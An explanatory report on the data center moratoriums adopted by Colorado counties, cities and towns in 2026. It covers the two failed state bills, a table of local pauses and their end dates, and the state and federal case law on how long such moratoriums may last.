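# Colorado local governments' data center moratoriums of 2026

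## Background: data centers, local land-use powers and the failed state bills

During 2026 a growing number of Colorado counties, cities and towns adopted moratoriums on new data centers, temporarily halting the acceptance or processing of applications for them. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses networked computers and their power and cooling equipment. The local governments generally said they wanted time to write rules. Jefferson County, west of Denver, had no clear definition of a data center in its zoning policy, and the closest definition it had was almost 50 years old.

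Sara Wilson (2026) described the main cases in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, published by the nonprofit news outlet Colorado Newsline on August 10. The Denver weekly Westword republished the report with a map as *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers* (2026), and the public radio station KUNC also carried it. The report covers eight moratoriums, lasting from six months in Boulder County and Monument to five years in the small town of Lochbuie, and a size cap in Longmont. Other places kept accepting projects. Weld County, for example, changed its code in April to allow smaller data centers in industrial areas. Critics worried about electricity and water use, higher utility bills, diesel exhaust from generators and fan noise. They also blamed the state legislature, which had considered two data center bills in the spring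 and passed neither.

### Data centers and their demand for power

Companies have run data centers for decades to keep websites online, process payments and stream video. The centers range from a single room in an office to buildings covering millions of square feet. *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the legislature's nonpartisan staff, distinguishes five types. An enterprise data center houses one company's own machines. In a colocation data center, which the memo also calls managed, the owner rents space and power to several customers. A cloud data center holds the machines of a provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, whose customers reach them over the internet. Edge data centers are smaller sites that cloud companies place near users to shorten the distance data travels. Hyperscale data centers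 are the very large ones, usually built for one of the biggest cloud or AI companies, though no single legal size threshold defines them. The types overlap because some are defined by ownership and others by purpose or size. A cloud company's building, for example, may well be hyperscale. Hyperscale and colocation sites together held 74 percent of the country's servers in 2024.

AI raised the demand for power because of the chips it runs on. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many more cores than an ordinary processor and does many calculations at once, which suits training and running AI models. US data centers' electricity use rose sharply from 2017, when servers with GPUs were introduced for AI work. Vilonen and colleagues cite estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, that data centers used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4 percent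 in 2023, and will use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The equipment gives off heat and malfunctions or fails without extensive cooling. Newer hyperscale buildings use a smaller share of their electricity for cooling and lighting than older data centers do, but they use more electricity in total because they are much larger.

Colorado's bills and local rules mostly set their limits in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, 1,000 kW each), which are easy to misread. A kilowatt is a rate of electricity use, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount used in one hour at that rate. A small data center whose computers draw 75 kW uses 75 kWh in an hour and 1,800 kWh in a day. An average Colorado household uses 8,302 kWh a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* (2026), or about 23 kWh a day. The data center would therefore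 use as much electricity as 79 homes. Planners working on Boulder County's *DC-26-0003*, a proposed code change with a 75 kW cap, instead equated 75 kW with the daily use of 2.5 homes, a comparison that fits the 75 kWh the data center would use in one hour.

Counts of Colorado's data centers differ slightly. Vilonen and colleagues gave about 57 in February, the Federation of American Scientists counted 68 in operation in June and another 17 proposed or under development, and Wilson gave about 60 in August. Council member Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez said at a meeting in May that about 50 operate in Denver alone. Her figure is approximate, but if it is roughly right, most of the state's data centers are in Denver.

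Few of Colorado's data centers are very large. Wilson names one hyperscale site, which QTS operates in Aurora, south of Denver International Airport. The Federation of American Scientists, which defines hyperscale as 100 MW or more, found no such sites in operation and five proposed or under construction. Both accounts may be right, because QTS was still expanding in August and Wilson used the term for a type of campus, without a megawatt threshold. Colorado's disputes have concerned projects that are modest by regional standards. In a June explainer, The Colorado Sun (2026) put the CoreSite data center in north Denver, which helped prompt the city's moratorium, at 65 to 75 MW when complete. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico calls for 2,500 MW, and a proposal near Utah's Great Salt Lake calls for up to 9,000 MW.

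### Who decides what goes where

Permission to build comes mainly from local government. Each city or town writes the land use code for the area within its limits, setting which uses are allowed where and on what conditions. The county writes the code for unincorporated land, which is land outside any city or town. State law gives county commissioners the power to zone this land (Public.Law, *Unincorporated territory*). Larimer County (2026) states on its moratorium web page that county zoning applies only outside incorporated cities and towns.

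A county moratorium therefore does not always cover the whole county. Boulder County's moratorium does not bind Longmont, which lies mostly within the county and set its own limit. Denver and Broomfield are exceptions because each is both a city and a county, with one council deciding for the whole territory. A city may also annex an area beside it if a majority of the landowners there, holding more than half of the land, petition to join. The city's code then replaces the county's, so annexation by a willing city could allow a developer to avoid a county moratorium.

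### Two bills and a late compromise

The legislature could have set terms for the whole state. Democrats sponsored both of the 2026 bills, and the two started from opposite ends.

Representative Alex Valdez of Denver wanted to attract the industry with House Bill 26-1030. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026), the bill would have exempted operators of certified data centers from state sales and use tax on qualifying equipment for 20 years, with a possible 10 more. In return, an operator would have had to commit at least $250 million within five years, break ground within two, and meet conditions on jobs, wages, water and backup generators. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1030* (2026) estimated the lost tax at $4.4 million in the first budget year, $29 million in the second and $59.1 million in the third. It assumed that three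 projects would qualify in 2027, five in 2028 and seven in 2029, but warned that the real numbers were very uncertain. Two income tax credits for Colorado households depend on how much revenue the state takes in, so the exemption would also have reduced those credits by about $105.8 million in the second year, more than covering that year's loss.

Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville sponsored Senate Bill 26-102, which focused on setting conditions for large data centers. As set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026), the bill would have applied to any new data center with a peak demand above 30 MW, to groups of new ones above 60 MW together, and to existing ones that grew by as much. From 2031, operators would have had to obtain enough renewable electricity to equal their whole annual use and match some share of that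 use hour by hour. An operator can meet an annual target by buying surplus solar power at noon and running on gas at night, but hourly matching requires renewable power in the same hour that the computers run. The state Public Utilities Commission would have had to decide by mid-2030 how much hourly matching was feasible.

The bill also aimed to protect other customers from paying for power plants and lines built for a data center that closes early or never opens. It would have required operators to pay up front or sign contracts of at least 15 years to cover the cost of serving them, and it would have barred utilities from offering them the discounts known as economic development rates.

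SB 26-102 dealt partly with work that cities and counties have since taken up. Under the bill, the state's Department of Local Affairs would have published model codes for large data centers by June 30, 2027. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note, *SB 26-102* (2026), budgeted $400,000 for consultants to draft them. Local governments would have kept their power over land use, except that they could not have made a large data center a use by right, meaning one that the code allows in a zone without a case-by-case decision.

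Neither bill got past its first committee. On May 7, Valdez asked the House Energy and Environment Committee to postpone House Bill 1030 indefinitely, which is how the legislature kills a bill, and the committee agreed, 11 to 2. Valdez had told reporters that nothing satisfied the environmental coalition and that Wyoming would benefit, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). On May 11, the Senate Transportation and Energy Committee voted 9 to 0 to kill the other bill at Kipp's request.

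*Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* (Best, 2026) gives the fullest account of the compromise that Kipp's side worked on over the weekend between those votes. The new text limited incentives to two projects a year from 2029 through 2034, included a mechanism to secure the construction work for union trades, and kept a mandatory community review. It went out at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, ahead of a hearing on Monday and the end of the session on Wednesday. Kipp arrived at the Capitol believing the bill had the votes, then found labor representatives lobbying against it. The electricians' and pipefitters' unions had wanted incentives, and labor felt shut out of the talks, a complaint Kipp rejected. The sponsors never formally introduced the compromise, citing lackluster interest, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry*.

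Labor was one obstacle, and the utilities' lack of support was another. A source in the utility sector told Best that even people committed to cutting emissions found several provisions unworkable, including hourly matching. (As introduced, the bill left the percentage to the commission, which weakens that objection somewhat.) Colorado Counties Inc., the counties' association, also opposed the bill. Another of Best's sources said local governments thought it intruded on their authority over siting, and Senator Byron Pelton, a former Logan County commissioner, said commissioners had texted him that morning to say the bill was "still not there yet." Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026) counted 196 registered lobbyists working on one or both bills for 150 clients.

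Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the Senate committee, said the outcome left Colorado with neither incentives nor guardrails. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers kill both major data center bills* (2026) described regulation as resting with the Public Utilities Commission for now. The commission controls what the state's investor-owned utilities, Xcel Energy and Black Hills Energy, may charge, but it does not write zoning codes. With no state law on siting, councils and county commissioners were left to decide where data centers could be built.

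Several officials described it that way. Denver's council voted for its moratorium on May 18, less than a week after the session ended, and council member Diana Romero Campbell was glad that the city was "not waiting for the state to decide." Brown, however, told Wilson that the pauses showed the need for minimum statewide standards, since a moratorium expires and something has to follow it.

The failed bills only partly explain the moratoriums. Larimer County adopted its moratorium on January 27, two weeks before Kipp's bill was on the calendar, and Denver was already considering one when the bills died. The counties' association had opposed the bill that would have supplied its members with model codes. Its members kept their authority over siting and remained responsible for writing the rules.

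### The national wave

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August most states, like Colorado, had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers. Most of these governments wanted time to write standards, not an outright ban. New York's governor had gone further and paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year.

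Counts of local data center pauses differ widely, and much of the gap comes from what each tracker includes. On July 28, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported approved moratoriums in at least 100 localities. Days later, The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* (2026) gave a count of more than 500, which drew on thousands of legal documents and local news reports and included permanent bans. In October, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) also counted moratoriums and bans together. That month, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reported that an audit of construction moratoriums by the research firm SemiAnalysis had found more than 300. Timing also affects the totals, because The Information found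 more than 150 new bans in July alone, and expired pauses drop out of any count of active ones.

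## Which Colorado governments paused, and for how long

At least 27 Colorado local governments, including nine counties and at least 18 cities and towns, adopted moratoriums on data centers between October 2025 and early December 2026. The municipal figure comes from the Colorado Municipal League, an association of 269 cities and towns, and was reported on November 30 in Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). The county figure excludes Prowers County because the copy of its resolution on the county website is unsigned.

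Most counties paused for about six months at a time, while most cities and towns with known terms chose a year or more. The table begins with the eight places in Wilson's August report, then lists twelve others roughly in order of adoption. The end date is an estimate where a government set only a length. A dash marks unknown information.

| Place | Adopted | Length | End date | Status in early December 2026 |
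|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | May 18, 2026 | One year | May 21, 2027 | In force |
| Jefferson County | May 19, 2026 | Ten months | March 2027 | In force |
| Larimer County | January 27, 2026 | 30 days, then two extensions | February 25, 2027 | In force |
| Boulder County | June 2, 2026 | Six months | November 10, 2026 | Over; county adopted rules |
| Broomfield | July 7, 2026 | 18 months | About January 2028 | In force |
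| Woodland Park | July 2026 | 18 months | About January 2028 | In force |
| Monument | By August 10, 2026 | Six months | By February 2027 | Unclear |
| Lochbuie | July 2026 | Five years | About July 2031 | In force |
| Logan County | October 21, 2025 | 180 days | February 17, 2026 | Over; county adopted rules |
| Phillips County | February 27, 2026 | Six months | August 27, 2026 | Over, unless extended |
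| Kiowa County | April 9, 2026 | Six months | October 9, 2026 | Over, unless extended |
| Saguache County | May 5, 2026 | Six months | About November 5, 2026 | Over, unless extended |
| Prowers County | June 2026 (unsigned copy) | Six months | December 2026 | Unclear |
| Archuleta County | June 16, 2026 | Six months | About December 16, 2026 | In force |
| Rio Blanco County | July 21, 2026 | — | — | Unclear |
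| Alma | By September 1, 2026 | Two years | By September 2028 | In force |
| Palmer Lake | By September 1, 2026 | Six months | By March 2027 | Unclear |
| Paonia | By September 1, 2026 | One year | By September 2027 | In force |
| Berthoud | September 22, 2026 | One year | About September 2027 | In force |
| Aurora | November 23, 2026 | Ten months | September 2027 | In force |

### Moratoriums, bans, caps and code changes

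A moratorium expires and leaves the land use code unchanged, while a ban forbids data centers with no end date. A size cap forbids only data centers above a certain size. A code change can include a ban or a cap, or it can just set out where data centers may go and under what conditions.

Longmont's council voted in June to cap data centers at 100 MW, which Wilson described as 5 percent of the region's grid. *Data Centers*, McHugh's (2026) roundup for the Colorado Municipal League, listed the decision as a ban on hyperscale centers. "Cap" and "ban" are both fair descriptions, but the decision is not a moratorium because the limit on larger projects has no end date.

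Weld County, northeast of Denver, changed its code without adopting a moratorium. In March the commissioners gave themselves more time to write the ordinance, although a site zoned industrial since 1976 was already being evaluated for a data center. They approved the new rules 4 to 1 on April 6, after about three hours of public comment (Weld County, 2026). Commissioner James voted against them.

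Other places also acted without pausing. McHugh listed Hayden, which allows data centers in industrial areas within size and power limits, and Oak Creek, which adopted permissive zoning. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) reports that Colorado Springs issued guardrails for developers in mid-August while its council prepared to vote on a project, and that Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate that month for a data center under construction in Parker.

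A very long moratorium is harder to tell apart from a ban. Lochbuie's lasts five years, which a company choosing a site in 2026 would probably treat as a refusal. In October, Aurora considered an indefinite moratorium, which would have differed from a ban mainly in its purpose.

### The plains counties and Larimer County

The earliest known moratorium was in Logan County, on Colorado's northeastern plains. Commissioners adopted it on October 21, 2025, and applied it to battery, solar and wind projects as well as data centers. The county discussed a possible request for a data center of nearly 2,000 MW, according to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of local moratoriums. That is more than 25 times the planned size of the CoreSite data center in Denver.

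Logan County's new rules took effect on February 17, about two months before its 180-day moratorium was due to end. County officials still expected a proposal for a data center that could be worth $15 billion, on land used mainly for winter wheat, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

Larimer County, which includes Fort Collins, was the first government to adopt a moratorium on the Front Range, the heavily populated strip along the eastern edge of the Rockies. Its commissioners adopted a 30-day moratorium on January 27. After a public hearing on February 9, they extended it to August 25, and on July 13 they extended it again to February 25, 2027, for a total of almost 13 months. The county's code did not define data centers or have rules for them. Staff were studying water and power use, noise, appearance, heat and suitable locations,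 but the county had received no application for a specific site, according to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations* (2026).

Phillips County, in the state's northeastern corner, adopted a six-month moratorium on February 27. Its commissioners cited growing data center development in the region and more questions about the county's rules. Data centers already needed a major land use permit, but *Authorizing the Adoption of a Temporary Moratorium on Processing Applications* (2026) found that the existing regulations did not adequately address the possible harm. The commissioners passed the resolution as an emergency measure so that nobody could file an application before the county had considered new rules.

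Six weeks later, Kiowa County, on the southeastern plains, adopted much of the same text. Its *Authorizing the Adoption of an Emergency Temporary Moratorium on Processing Applications* (2026) has almost the same definition of a data center, the same instructions to staff and the same sentence about the county's legal authority. The title and findings name Kiowa County, but the clause that enacts the moratorium still halts applications for facilities "wholly or partially within Phillips County."

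Read literally, the clause stops nothing in Kiowa County, and Kiowa's commissioners have no authority over land in Phillips County. But the rest of the resolution makes their intention clear. They also added to the text they copied, citing a concern that developers could acquire rights under the old rules before the county had time to consider new ones.

Saguache County, in southern Colorado's San Luis Valley, adopted a moratorium on May 5, about a week before the legislature adjourned. Eric Eriksen, chief executive of the valley's electric cooperative, had told the commissioners on April 21 that the cooperative had received three inquiries about "rural data centers." Woods (2026) reports in *Saguache County places moratorium on data center projects* that the draft resolution mistakenly referred to inquiries at the county's land use department. An administrator there said that no one had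 approached the office, and the commissioners corrected the text before adopting it.

Eriksen wanted the business because farms had been using less power, which he wrote left capacity for small data centers that could help lower rates. Commissioner Liza Marron said everybody in the county was upset about data centers. Neighboring Alamosa County had also received a few questions, but its land use director, Richard Hubler, described plans for new code language and thought some small, container-sized data centers might suit the valley's grid.

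Two more southern Colorado counties turned to moratoriums in June. Prowers County, which borders Kiowa County, drafted a six-month pause because officials expected applications before they could finish amending the zoning rules. The online copy of Prowers County's *Resolution Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Processing Special Use Permit Applications* (2026) has blanks for the resolution number, the day and the signatures, so it is good evidence of what the county planned but weaker evidence that the commissioners voted for the pause.

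Archuleta County's board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium on June 16, after Commissioner Veronica Medina raised the subject at a work session earlier that day. Medina argued that the county's infrastructure and water supply could not support a data center. Chaney (2026), in *Moratorium on data centers approved by Archuleta County Board*, also reported Medina's view that a county could adopt a moratorium for only six months at a time. Medina suggested asking voters at some point whether they wanted a long-term ban.

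### Denver and its neighbors

Denver took longer to reach a vote. The city announced its proposal in February, the week after Logan County lifted its moratorium. A council committee approved the bill for filing on March 31, and the full council scheduled a public hearing for May 18, by which time the legislature had adjourned.

Nearly 60 people came to comment at the hearing. Many lived in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, the north Denver neighborhoods beside the CoreSite project, and they spoke mainly about health and water. One speaker wanted a permanent ban instead of a pause. Julian Aguilar, a representative of an electricians' union, defended data center construction as a source of at least ten years of wages and benefits for members. The Downtown Denver Partnership, a business group, was neutral on the bill but thought it was reasonable to pause before writing rules.

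The council approved the moratorium unanimously. Its reasons included the lack of zoning rules for data centers and concerns about water, energy, noise, air quality and the possibility that other customers would pay for data centers' power. Council president Amanda Sandoval also apologized to the CoreSite project's neighbors and called the city's handling of it a misstep, Denver7 reported.

Denver's moratorium runs from May 21, 2026, to May 21, 2027. In August, the city began recruiting a working group with members from utilities, labor, industry, advocacy groups and neighborhoods. Axios reported that the group's recommendations were due by May 2027 and that the council would take up a package of policies that summer. The moratorium would therefore expire before the council voted on the rules, unless the council extended it or acted sooner.

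Jefferson County's commissioners voted on May 19, the day after Denver, for a pause through March 2027. Wilson described the vote as an extension of an existing moratorium, while Denver7 described it as a decision to halt new applications. All three commissioners defended the vote, which came during a historic drought. Rachel Zenzinger wanted to study the effects on water, electricity, telecommunications, roads and public health, and on the areas where homes meet land prone to wildfire. Lesley Dahlkemper acknowledged that a data center could bring jobs but said the commissioners had to weigh its effect on the community. Andy Kerr called land, water and energy the county's most cherished resources.

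Boulder County's commissioners were more openly hostile to the industry. On June 2 they unanimously adopted a moratorium of up to six months on applications for data centers and detention centers, neither of which the county's code defined. Commissioner Claire Levy worried that without a definition the county might have to allow them even if their effects were unacceptable. Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026) reports that Commissioner Marta Loachamin raised the possibility of prohibiting both. The commissioners held their public hearing on July 2, a month after the moratorium began.

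Broomfield's council voted 9 to 0 on July 7 for an 18-month moratorium on data centers that need 10 MW or more. City officials wanted time to write rules on zoning and water, and they chose a period long enough to account for any state rules adopted in 2027, according to Denver7's *Broomfield approves 18-month pause on data center development* (2026). With a shorter moratorium, the city might have had to revise its new rules soon after adopting them.

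### Small towns, and Lochbuie's five years

In Woodland Park, in the mountains west of Colorado Springs, the council also chose 18 months. At a meeting on July 16, council member Catharine Nakai warned against a definition so broad that it would prevent the city, a Walmart or a Safeway from having a server room. Monument, north of Colorado Springs, chose six months. Wilson noted that both places are in conservative counties, so support for a pause extended beyond Denver and Boulder.

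Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, adopted the longest moratorium in the state. At a meeting on July 21, Mayor Jamie Jeffrey argued that the town should set a precedent for not rushing and give all its residents time to be heard. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, Jeffrey (2026) gave water as the main reason. The mayor wrote that Colorado depends heavily on mountain snow for water and that one large data center can use as much water as the whole town. Jeffrey also urged other towns to pass moratoriums.

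The need to hear from residents explains a pause, but it does not obviously explain a five-year pause, since Boulder County wrote and adopted its rules in just over five months. Concern about water explains the length better, because a town that thinks it lacks the water for a large data center cannot solve that problem with a new zoning definition.

Rio Blanco County, in the northwest, approved a moratorium on the same day as Lochbuie's July meeting (Henderson, 2026, *Commissioners approve data center moratorium*). By September 1, the municipal league's list also included Palmer Lake (six months), Paonia (one year) and the mountain town of Alma (two years). Alma's *An Ordinance Establishing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) applies to medium and large data centers and halts both building permits and land use applications.

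Berthoud, between Longmont and Fort Collins, adopted a one-year moratorium on September 22. The vote was 5 to 2 (Heltzell, 2026, *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*), whereas the votes in Denver, Broomfield, Boulder County and Archuleta County had all been unanimous.

### Aurora changes course

Aurora already had the QTS campus. Its council rejected a moratorium in August while the city worked on stricter operating standards, but pressure for another vote continued into the fall. On October 19, Mayor Mike Coffman canceled a special meeting because an indefinite moratorium did not have enough support, according to Harford (2026) in *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*.

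A week later, on October 26, the council voted down a moratorium. Residents called out "shame," and one of them, Gary Zimmerman, told the members they had failed the public (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*).

The issue returned within a month. Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) reported on November 18 that the council would consider a new moratorium proposal and a rule about relocating the disputed Trident data center project. On November 23 the council adopted a moratorium that runs through September 2027. Harford's *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026) quotes Coffman as grateful "that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed."

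The moratorium Aurora passed had an end date, unlike the indefinite one that Coffman could not find votes for. The end date may have made it easier to support, though four weeks of continued public anger could also explain the change. Lists from August or October that show Aurora without a moratorium are out of date.

### What happened when six months ran out

Only Logan and Boulder counties are known to have replaced a moratorium of about six months with rules. Boulder County's commissioners unanimously adopted their rules on November 10, about three weeks before the moratorium was due to expire. The new code permanently forbids any data center whose computers draw more than 50 kW, which rules out most developers' projects. VandenEinde (2026) reported in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* that the vote ended the moratorium.

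Larimer County extended its initial 30-day moratorium by about six months, then by another six in July, when it was still writing rules. Six months was enough for Boulder and Logan counties, but it may not be for a county that starts without a definition of a data center.

The moratoriums in Phillips, Kiowa and Saguache counties have all passed their original end dates. Phillips and Kiowa had each allowed their commissioners to extend the pause by another vote. Without an extension or new rules, both counties would have gone back to regulations that their commissioners had considered potentially inadequate. Archuleta County faces the same choice around December 16, as does Prowers County sometime in December if its resolution took effect. The Prowers resolution allows the board to extend the pause if it needs more time to finish its code amendments.

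### Counting the moratoriums

Published counts for Colorado vary widely, and several were incomplete when they appeared. In April, *Colorado Moratoria* listed only Logan County, Larimer County and Denver's pending bill. It omitted Phillips County's resolution from February and Kiowa County's from earlier that month.

*Five Colorado Cities and Counties Pause or Ban New Data Centers* (Bavto, June 21, 2026) counted five Front Range governments that had acted since May. The five included Longmont, which has a cap, and Larimer County, whose moratorium dated from January. The count left out the rural counties. Complete Colorado's August 6 opinion article, *Local policy patchwork adds to Colorado's data center dilemma* (2026), named only four moratoriums and described Broomfield as still considering one, a month after the council's 9 to 0 vote.

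Wilson's report of August 10 and McHugh's list of September 1 together cover 11 governments with moratoriums. Each includes eight, and five appear in both: Denver, Broomfield, Woodland Park, Monument and Lochbuie. Wilson's other three are counties, which McHugh's municipal list excludes. McHugh's other three are Alma, Palmer Lake and Paonia.

The league's count then rose from eight to at least 18 in three months. Some of that increase may reflect late reporting, because McHugh had asked municipalities to tell the league about any action they had taken. Ten of the 18 can be identified: the eight on McHugh's list, plus Berthoud and Aurora. Buena Vista and Fort Lupton may also be among the 18. Fort Lupton's moratorium had its first reading in October.

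Even the larger figure is only about 7 percent of the league's members. Many of the others may have no specific rules in place if a developer applies. In May, the city of Denver said that 71 percent of Colorado cities had no data center regulations.

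## How long a moratorium may last under Colorado law

Colorado law sets no single time limit for moratoriums. A county that imposes one without a public hearing may keep it for at most six months, a limit that does not apply to cities and towns. A county that holds hearings may keep a moratorium for a reasonable time while it finishes its planning, and the Colorado Supreme Court has approved one of about ten months. A very long moratorium by any local government could conflict with state law or require the government to compensate landowners.

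### The six-month rule and the Enabling Act

Counties have only the powers that the state constitution or the legislature gives them, plus the implied powers they reasonably need to exercise them. A county moratorium therefore needs a basis in statute.

Section 30-28-121 of the Colorado Code, *Temporary Regulations* (2021), is the only Colorado planning statute that plainly describes a county moratorium. While a county planning commission is working on a zoning plan, the county commissioners may prohibit or regulate the construction of homes and of business, commercial or industrial buildings on any unincorporated land. They can do this by resolution and without a public hearing, but only for a limited period "not to exceed six months." The legislature first passed the section in 1939 and amended it in 1974.

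The limit probably explains why so many of the county pauses last about six months.

The Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act, also from 1974, is much broader. Colorado's population had grown by about a quarter in the 1960s, and city and county attorneys complained that they lacked the power to deal with the resulting land use conflicts. The Enabling Act lets local governments protect wildlife habitat, control developments that would change population density, and regulate land use according to its impact on the community. A catch-all clause covers other planning for orderly land use, consistent with constitutional rights. The act does not mention moratoriums, but it provides that where another law sets requirements for regulating land use, those requirements take precedence. The central question in a lawsuit from Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, was whether the six-month limit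 was one of those requirements.

### Droste v. Pitkin County

The Droste family owned about 925 acres between Aspen and Snowmass Village. Since 1974, the county's zoning had allowed single-family houses there by right on lots of ten acres or more. In the 1990s the county paid the family nearly $8 million for conservation easements, which protected elk migration routes and other habitat on about 600 acres. The family applied to develop three projects in 2000 and 2002, and the county denied them all. In February 2003 a representative of the family discussed three more possible applications with the county but did not file any.

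On March 12, 2003, Pitkin County stopped processing most land use applications in the area. State law required the county to adopt a master plan, a long-range guide to development, by January 8, 2004. The commissioners wanted to study the land and write suitable zoning before more building took place, and they expected the work to take 60 days. They held a public hearing on the moratorium on April 9. After a second hearing on May 14, they extended it into the first week of January, for a total of about ten months.

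The Drostes sued on the day of the second hearing. They argued that section 30-28-121 was the only provision in Colorado land use law that authorized a moratorium, so a county could pause development only while adopting a zoning plan and for no more than six months. The case concerned only the meaning of the statutes, and the Drostes did not claim that the county owed them compensation.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Droste v. The Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007) upheld the county's moratorium. Justice Hobbs, writing for the majority, began with the Enabling Act. The legislature had given counties broad power to plan and had ordered Pitkin County to write a master plan based on careful studies. The majority reasoned that this power necessarily implied a power to suspend applications for a reasonable time while the county prepared the plan. Without a pause, landowners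 who expected stricter rules would have a reason to build quickly.

Hobbs concluded that the six-month limit in section 30-28-121 did not apply. The majority accepted that a specific law overrides a general one but found no conflict between that section and the Enabling Act. It read the section as an additional power that lets commissioners act without a hearing while adopting a zoning plan, subject to the strict time limit. Because Pitkin County had held hearings, it could rely on the Enabling Act instead. The majority said a longer moratorium under that act may last only as long as is reasonable for preparing the plan and remains subject to the law on compensating property owners.

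Justice Eid dissented, joined by Justice Coats. Eid pointed out that the moratorium had been in effect for nearly a month before the commissioners held their first hearing. Eid read the six-month limit as the kind of requirement that should control under the Enabling Act. The legislature had dealt with both provisions in the same 1974 legislation, and it seemed odd to Eid that it would set a limit and give counties a way around it at the same time.

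Eid was most worried about open-ended pauses. Pitkin County's ordinance stayed in force until the commissioners ended it. It lasted ten months, but its terms would have allowed 20 or 30. A landowner could learn whether a pause was unreasonably long only by suing and waiting for a court ruling. Eid accepted that counties might need more than six months but thought they should ask the legislature for the extra time.

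The majority's reading is the law, but the dissent identified a weakness in it, because nobody can say in advance how many months are reasonable. Most of the 2026 moratoriums avoid part of this problem by stating an end date.

Another reason for caution in applying *Droste* to data centers is that the majority tied its holding to a master plan the state had ordered. The counties that paused data centers in 2026 were mostly revising their codes by choice, so a developer could argue that the ruling does not cover them. The counties have a good answer, since the Colorado Court of Appeals had ruled more broadly in the same case. According to the notes in the Colorado Code, it held that the six-month limit does not restrict a pause for studies under the Enabling Act. Eid also observed that Pitkin County's ordinance described the purpose as writing zoning regulations, which is close to what the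 data center counties were doing.

### Form and compensation

Doering (2026), in *Legal Corner*, a column for the Colorado Municipal League, cites *Deighton v. City Council*, a 1994 state appeals court ruling that a municipality cannot suspend an ordinance by any less formal act. Zoning rules are usually ordinances, so a city or town council that wants to suspend them with a moratorium must pass another ordinance, with all the usual steps, rather than a motion or resolution.

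Denver's council passed an ordinance after a public hearing, which The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026) described as required. Alma's trustees also adopted an ordinance, on August 18, but Town of Alma records show that it took effect only 30 days after publication. An ordinance can therefore leave a gap in which a developer could apply under the old rules. County commissioners avoid this gap when they rely on section 30-28-121, which lets them act by resolution.

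A government that follows the right procedure must still compensate landowners if its moratorium burdens their property so heavily that it amounts to a regulatory taking. The leading case concerned Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where a regional agency halted development while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The agency's two moratoriums lasted 32 months in total, and several hundred landowners sued.

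In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled for the agency, holding that a moratorium imposed during planning is not automatically a taking, according to ELR's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The planning publication CP&DR reports that Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that requiring governments to pay for every delay would make routine processes too expensive or lead officials to rush their decisions.

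Courts instead weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The length of the delay matters but does not decide the case alone. The justices suggested that a pause of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but they set no maximum. Dumas, then a law student, praised that restraint in a law review article. The Court rejected only an automatic right to compensation, so an owner with unusually heavy losses could still win under the balancing test, even if the pause lasted 32 months or less. CP&DR thought such wins would be rare, since the test "virtually always favors government interests."

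Colorado's appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Williams v. City of Central* (1995), a case about a ten-month halt to development in Central City's new gambling district. It held that changes in a property's value during a temporary moratorium are an ordinary part of owning land, unless the delay is extraordinary. Doering adds that the mere hope of getting a permit is usually too speculative to count as a reasonable expectation. Owners who should have expected new rules also have a weaker claim.

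Data center developers would have trouble on several of these points. A data center moratorium blocks one use of the land and usually leaves others available, so the land may keep much of its value. A company that bought a Colorado site in late 2026, after a year of well-publicized moratoriums, would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one. A company that bought earlier and spent heavily on permits and engineering would have a stronger case.

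### The fracking moratorium that failed

A local rule can also fail through preemption, which means that state law overrides it where the two conflict. Colorado's constitution protects home-rule cities, which govern themselves under their own charters, from state interference in purely local matters. But if the state also has an interest in the subject, state law prevails in a conflict.

In November 2013, Fort Collins voters approved a five-year moratorium on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, and on storing its waste in the city. The stated purpose was to study the effects on health and property values. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association sued, and the Colorado Supreme Court struck down the moratorium in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). On the same day, the court struck down a permanent fracking ban in Longmont, the city that capped the size of data centers in 2026.

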